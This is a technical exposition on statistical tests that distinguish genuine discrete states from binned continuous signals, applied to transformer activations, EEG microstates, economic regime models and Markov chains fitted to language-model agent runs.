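If the input determines the state exactly, every belief lies at a corner, and a finite set of labels is the right description. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied such a task in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*. A model reads a list of operations and writes the resulting state after each one. In the simplest version, the states are the numbers 0 to 59, and each operation adds a number and keeps the remainder after division by 60. The other versions also have 60 states but more complicated rules.

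Transformers that wrote out the intermediate states learned all three versions almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the activations of individual components with activations from a prompt that led to a different state. The predictions depended mainly on the first feed-forward layer and the last few feed-forward layers, and little on individual attention heads.

In the final feed-forward layer, they could assign 90% of neurons to a particular resulting state. To see whether different prompts for the same state activated the same neurons, they computed

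$$\text{compression} = \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|},$$

where $N_p$ is the set of neurons active on prompt $p$. This is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. It was close to 1 for prompts that led to the same state and close to 0 for prompts that led to different states. The comparison was made separately at each step of the solution. Across steps, the same state seems to use partly different neurons, so the match with an automaton is less exact than the scores suggest.

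The strongest evidence for discrete states comes from errors in the written solution. Errors in earlier states hardly affected the next answer, but an error in the latest state reduced accuracy to 1.7%. The latest written state and the next operation were therefore enough to determine the answer, as in an automaton. A transition table describes this network well because its states directly affect its answers, though the task also required it to write each state as a separate token.

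When Zhang and colleagues included false latest states in the training data, accuracy with such errors rose to 89.6%. The network had apparently learned to recover the correct state from its activations at the previous step, rather than relying only on the written label.

The automaton also had a length limit, which the task does not. After training on sequences of up to 20 operations, the transformer solved 99% of sequences of length 20, 24% of length 24 and none of length 30. The match between active neurons and states also fell sharply beyond the longest training length.

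## Tests that separate real states from bins

Two series with the same transition matrix can come from very different systems. When an AR(1) process with φ = 0.9 is cut at its median, each label has a self-transition rate of 0.856. A true two-state chain that stays in its state with probability 0.856 gives the same rates if its readings center on −1 in one state and 1 in the other, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, because a cut at 0 then recovers the state almost without error. The table shows what six tests would find for these two series with unlimited data.

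| Test | Quantity | Binned AR(1) | Two-state chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | number of peaks | 1 | 2 |
| Threshold sweep | share of steps that change the label, with the cut at 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.144, 0.126, 0.086 | 0.144, 0.148, 0.286 |
| Markov order | chance that the label repeats, after a repeat and after a change | 0.884, 0.695 | 0.856, 0.856 |
| Visit lengths | chance of leaving, just after entry and late in a long visit | 0.31, 0.08 | 0.14, 0.14 |
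| Surrogates | self-transition rate in the data and in linear surrogates | 0.856, 0.856 | 0.856, 0.740 |
| Prediction | mean squared error for the next reading, from the current value (linearly) and from the label alone | 0.19, 0.48 | 0.55, 0.53 |

Every test separates these two series, but they are easy to tell apart. Each test can also indicate states where there are none or miss states that exist. Several of these misses occur when the standard deviation of the chain's noise is raised from 0.2 to 1.

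### One peak or two

If a system spends its time in two states with different typical values, its readings should pile up around both. The usual test is Hartigan and Hartigan's *dip test*, which Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, describe and modify. Let $F_N(x)$ be the share of the $N$ readings at or below $x$. For a distribution with one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the distance from $F_N$ to the nearest curve $G$ of that kind:

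$$\text{Dip} = \min_{G}\,\max_x\,|F_N(x) - G(x)|.$$

The analyst compares the result with dips from uniform random samples of the same size.

Those samples consist of independent draws, which is a problem for slowly changing measures. For estimating an average, 300 readings of the AR(1) process are only as informative as about 16 independent ones, and a series that happens to stay near two values for long periods can appear to have two peaks. Comparing the dip with dips from simulated AR(1) series avoids this false positive. In very large samples, the test also detects irregularities too small to matter. Di Martino and colleagues therefore express the dip in standard deviations from its expected value, but for a distribution with two real peaks this score grows with $\sqrt N$, so a higher score may only reflect a larger sample.

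A distribution of activations can have two real peaks without discrete states. The values of a sine wave cluster at its two extremes because the wave changes most slowly there. Pooling activations from two kinds of prompt can also produce two peaks, even if activations never switch between the peaks within a single text.

Real states can also share a single peak. An equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. The noisier chain is exactly at that limit, so its distribution has one flat-topped peak. States that differ in variability or in what follows them may have the same average and no separate peaks.

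With whole activation vectors, the peaks may be visible only along one direction. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) describes clustering one random half of the data to find a promising direction, then projecting the other half onto it and running the dip test. Using the same half for both steps would bias the test towards finding two peaks, because clustering favours directions that separate the data. For activations, each text should go entirely into one half, since neighbouring tokens are not independent.

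### Moving the threshold

A threshold can move within the gap between two well-separated states without changing many labels. In the two-state chain, fewer than 1 reading in 700 falls between −0.4 and 0.4, so any threshold in that range gives nearly the same transition matrix. A threshold at 1 splits the high state down the middle, so noise alone keeps changing the label. The AR(1) process has no gap, so the share of steps that change the label declines smoothly as the threshold moves away from the centre.

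Moving the threshold slightly is not enough for this test. Moving the AR(1) cut from 0 to 0.25 lowers the share of steps that cross it only from 0.144 to 0.139, because a smooth curve is nearly flat around its maximum. A sine wave gives a false positive even in a wide sweep, because it crosses every level between its extremes exactly twice per cycle. In the tent map, too, every cut from 2/3 to 3/4 forbids the same step.

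The test would miss the real states in the noisier chain. The label changes on 33.4% of steps with the cut at 0, 33.2% at 0.5 and 30.5% at 1, a smooth decline like that of the AR(1) process.

High thresholds can also mislead researchers who measure the size of each excursion above the cut. Villegas, di Santo and colleagues (2019), in *Timeseries thresholding and the definition of avalanche size*, studied this in the continuous-time version of the AR(1) process. When the threshold was high and they measured each excursion's full area above zero, temporary effects hid the true relation between the size and frequency of large excursions. Font-Clos, Pruessner and colleagues (2014), in *The perils of thresholding*, studied a birth–death process, a random model of a growing and shrinking population. They found that thresholding adds a range of sizes that follows a power law whose exponent is unrelated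 to the true one.

### Testing the Markov order

The standard test asks whether the label before the current one helps predict the next. It is a likelihood-ratio test, of the type treated by Anderson and Goodman (1957), in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*. Let $f_{ijk}$ be the number of times labels $i$, $j$ and $k$ occur in that order, and define $f_{ij}$, $f_{jk}$ and $f_j$ in the same way. von Wegner and Laufs (2018), in *Information-Theoretical Analysis of EEG Microstate Sequences in Python*, give the statistic as

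$$G = 2\sum_{i,j,k} f_{ijk}\,\ln\frac{f_{ijk}\,f_j}{f_{ij}\,f_{jk}}.$$

If the labels form a first-order chain and the record is long, $G$ follows a chi-square distribution with $m(m-1)^2$ degrees of freedom, where $m$ is the number of labels. To test order $k$ against order $k+1$, the analyst counts longer words, and the degrees of freedom become $m^k(m-1)^2$.

With two labels, the test has 2 degrees of freedom, so a $G$ above 5.99 rejects the first-order chain at the 5% level. In 1,000 readings, $G$ averages about 32 for the binned AR(1) process and about 2 for the two-state chain. In 100 readings, the AR(1) average is only about 5, so the test would not reject a first-order chain for most records of that length. The tent map cut at 2/3 passes the test at any record length because its labels do form a first-order chain.

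Real states observed through noise also fail the first-order Markov test. In the noisier chain, 16% of labels are wrong. A label repeats with probability 0.71 if it has just repeated, but 0.57 if it has just changed, because a change is often an error that the next label reverses. Higher Markov order therefore shows that the transition matrix doesn't fully describe the labels, but it can't distinguish a binned continuum from noisy states.

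Changing the clustering method doesn't establish whether the states are real. In *EEG Microstate Sequences From Different Clustering Algorithms Are Information-Theoretically Invariant*, the labels from five algorithms failed the Markov tests of orders 0, 1 and 2 in all 20 participants. Transition probabilities that change during the recording can also look like memory, because earlier labels give information about which probabilities currently apply. Von Wegner and Laufs test for this by comparing the transition matrices of successive blocks. In their 192-second example, the matrices differed more than chance would explain (p = 0.00002), though this test assumes a first-order chain, and the same recording had already failed the first-order test.

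### What sparse counts do to the test

The chi-square approximation requires a reasonable number of expected occurrences of each word. Testing order 4 against order 5 with four labels involves 4,096 possible words of six labels, most of which can't occur in a record of a few hundred. Pethel and Hahs (2013), in *Exact test for Markov order*, measured the effect on random chains whose order they knew. At a nominal 5% level and with 400 labels, the test wrongly rejected the true order this often:

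| True order | Chi-square test | Exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | 11% | 5% |
| 3 | 22% | 5% |
| 4 | 74% | 5% |

Doubling the record to 800 labels did not help at order 4, where the error rate was 77% even though Pethel and Hahs had reduced the degrees of freedom to allow for missing words. Sparse counts therefore make labels appear to have a longer memory than they do.

Their exact test replaces the chi-square distribution with artificial sequences that have the same first and last labels and the same transition counts as the record. In their example, a sequence of twelve binary labels has only 80 such arrangements. For longer records, the test draws arrangements at random with equal probability and counts how many have a statistic at least as extreme as the real one. To test a higher order, it preserves the counts of longer label sequences.

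An exact test can still miss real dependence when there are few labels. With 100 labels, a test of order 3 detected a real fourth-order dependence in only 56% of cases. Ordinary shuffling can't replace an exact test because it changes the first-order transitions that the comparison needs to hold fixed, as von Wegner and colleagues point out. *Exact goodness-of-fit tests for Markov chains* (2013) gives exact tests that also work with multiple sequences, which is useful for language-model data because they often consist of many short texts.

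### How long visits last

A first-order chain is equally likely to leave a state at every step of a visit, so visit lengths follow a geometric distribution,

$$P(\text{length} = k) = (1-a)\,a^{k-1},$$

where $a$ is the self-transition rate. The binned AR(1) process departs from this because readings that have just crossed the cut often cross back.

As a visit continues, the chance of leaving falls and then settles at a constant value. Majumdar, Bray and Ehrhardt calculated the probability of staying on the same side of the threshold for another step late in a long visit, in *Persistence of a Continuous Stochastic Process with Discrete-Time Sampling*. At φ = 0.8 it is 0.852, while the ordinary self-transition rate is 0.795. At φ = 0.9 it is about 0.92, compared with 0.856. A researcher who looked only at long visits would see a geometric tail and could mistake the bin for a state, because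 the falling chance of leaving that reveals the binning appears in the short visits.

A test for geometric visit lengths can mistake independent noise for real states, since noise has geometric visits wherever one puts the cut. Real states can fail the test in two ways. Some systems have a typical visit length, as in the networks of Torre and colleagues, where noise builds up before each switch. Mislabeled readings also break up long visits. If visits to each of two states last 100 readings on average and 1 reading in 100 is mislabeled, the measured average falls to 34.

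### What rejecting a linear surrogate means

Phase-randomized surrogates keep a recording's autocorrelation but make its values roughly Gaussian. This doesn't meaningfully change the AR(1) process, so the surrogates reproduce its self-transition rate. Consecutive readings of the two-state chain have a correlation of 0.69, and a Gaussian series with that correlation stays on the same side of its median only 74% of the time. With 1,000 readings, the chain's self-transition rate of 0.856 would be far outside the surrogates' range.

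That result rules out a stationary linear process with Gaussian noise, but the recording could be nonlinear, non-Gaussian or nonstationary without having states. For example, the exponential of the AR(1) process has the same median-split matrix as the original, with a self-transition rate of 0.856. Taking the exponential lowers the one-step correlation to 0.85, however, so its surrogates have a rate of only 0.823. With 10,000 readings, this difference would be clearly significant, although the series is only a stretched version of linear noise. Replacing the readings with Gaussian values in the same rank order before making the surrogates removes this false positive.

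The test can also miss states. The noisier chain has a self-transition rate of 0.666, and its surrogates have a rate of 0.616. With 300 readings, that difference is less than two standard errors. Some surrogates preserve the distribution of values as well as the autocorrelation. For two clear, equally common states, these two properties nearly determine the median-split self-transition rate, so the surrogates would match it. An analyst using them would have to compare something else, such as visit lengths.

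### Predicting readings that the model has not seen

A prediction test fits a discrete-state model and a continuous model to part of the data, then compares their predictions on the rest. For the AR(1) process, predicting the next value from the current one gives a mean squared error of 0.19. This is the lowest possible error, because what remains is new noise at each step. Predicting from the current bin label alone gives an error of 0.48, so binning has discarded useful information.

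In the two-state chain, squared error is only slightly lower when predicting from the state label (0.53) than when using a linear model (0.55). The linear model predicts a value between the two states, which minimizes the average error but almost never occurs. A better score is the logarithm of the probability density that a model assigns to each reading. By this measure, the two-state model beats the Gaussian linear model by about 0.90 nats per reading, a very large difference.

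If the system is nonlinear, an HMM that beats a linear model is only weak evidence of real states. In the tent map, for example, a linear prediction does no better than guessing the average, while predicting from the labels made by the cut at 2/3 reduces the squared error by a sixth. The continuous model used for comparison therefore needs to be as flexible as the HMM, as the work on stepping and ramping neurons showed.

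Economists face a similar choice between a single autoregression and one that switches between regimes. A *Markov-switching autoregression* contains both kinds of change:

$$y_t = \mu_{S_t} + \phi\,(y_{t-1}-\mu_{S_{t-1}}) + \sigma_{S_t}\varepsilon_t,$$

where the latent state $S_t$ sets the mean and sometimes the noise level. This is a fairer comparison than an ordinary HMM, because the autoregressive term can account for gradual change and leaves only the jumps for the states to explain.

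Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour (2024) explain in *MSTest* why the usual likelihood-ratio test doesn't work for testing the number of regimes. If there is only one regime, the switching probabilities don't affect the likelihood, so the data can't determine them. Those probabilities can also be 0 or 1, the limits of their range. Both problems break the assumptions behind the test's chi-square distribution. Their software can instead simulate data from the fitted one-regime model, refit both models to each simulation, and use the resulting likelihood ratios as the reference distribution. *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* (2018) derives a reference distribution mathematically for testing any number of regimes against one more. Either method can reject a single linear regime when the true process is smoothly nonlinear.

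### Checks on Markov chains fitted to AI agents

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies several of these tests to language-model agents, which work through a task in steps such as planning, calling a tool and reading the result. Its software, TraceToChain, turns each step into a list of features, clusters the steps and counts the transitions. It also adds two states, one for success and one for failure, so the fitted chain gives the probability that an agent succeeds within a given number of steps.

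The software accepts a chain only if it passes two checks. One uses the AIC to compare first-order and second-order chains, which amounts to rejecting the first-order chain when $G$ is more than twice its degrees of freedom. The other uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare how many steps successful runs took with the distribution the chain predicts. The software also reports uncertainty intervals for the transition probabilities.

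The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the AIC both accepted a first-order model for all 30 data sets simulated from a first-order chain. For 15 data sets from a second-order chain, the AIC rejected the first-order model every time, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test never did. A model can therefore predict when runs succeed but get the order of the steps wrong, much as protein models can have the right timescales and the wrong paths.

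The paper simulated 400 runs for each of seven agent designs, fitted a chain to half of each design's runs, and compared its predictions with the held-out half. The predicted probability of success by a given step was off by at most 0.053, and all seven chains passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

These simulations all came from real Markov chains with clearly separated states, and the feature noise was so small that steps of different kinds would hardly ever fall in the same cluster. The results show that the software can recover a chain that exists, but no simulation started from a continuous process. The AIC check would probably catch binned autocorrelated noise in a long enough record, but it would also reject real states if many of their labels were misread. The paper states that it does not establish whether real agent runs are Markov, and it leaves tests on raw benchmark runs to later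 work.

### An order of work for a suspected set of states

For someone with an activation measure that seems to move between states, the cheapest checks come first:

1. **Set aside some texts, then plot the continuous measure** against layer, token position and text length. If these variables predict the labels, the supported claim is that the measure drifts.
2. **Test the distribution for separate peaks**, using simulated autocorrelated series as the reference. Two peaks support the claim that readings concentrate around two values, but not that the system switches between them.
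3. **Move the thresholds across most of the range**, or vary the clustering. A rule that appears only for some cuts describes those labels. A rule that holds across a wide range is a candidate for a claim about the dynamics.
4. **Compare the table with linear surrogates**, after converting the readings to Gaussian ranks. If they match, the table summarizes the autocorrelation. If they don't, the data are not stationary linear Gaussian noise, and the next task is to look for drift and smooth nonlinearity.
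5. **Test the Markov order and the visit lengths**, with an exact test if counts are low. If both fit a first-order chain and the Chapman–Kolmogorov test agrees, the matrix can be used for forecasts over the intervals tested. If they fail, noisy states are still possible, and an HMM is a better model to try than a table of labels.
6. **Compare the HMM with flexible continuous models on the texts set aside.** A clear win supports the claim that discrete states describe the measure better than those particular alternatives do.
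7. **Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network, then intervene on the activations.** A difference from the untrained copy supports the claim that training produced the pattern. To support the claim that the network uses discrete states, swaps across a boundary should also change later behaviour as the grammar predicts, and by more than equally large swaps within a state.
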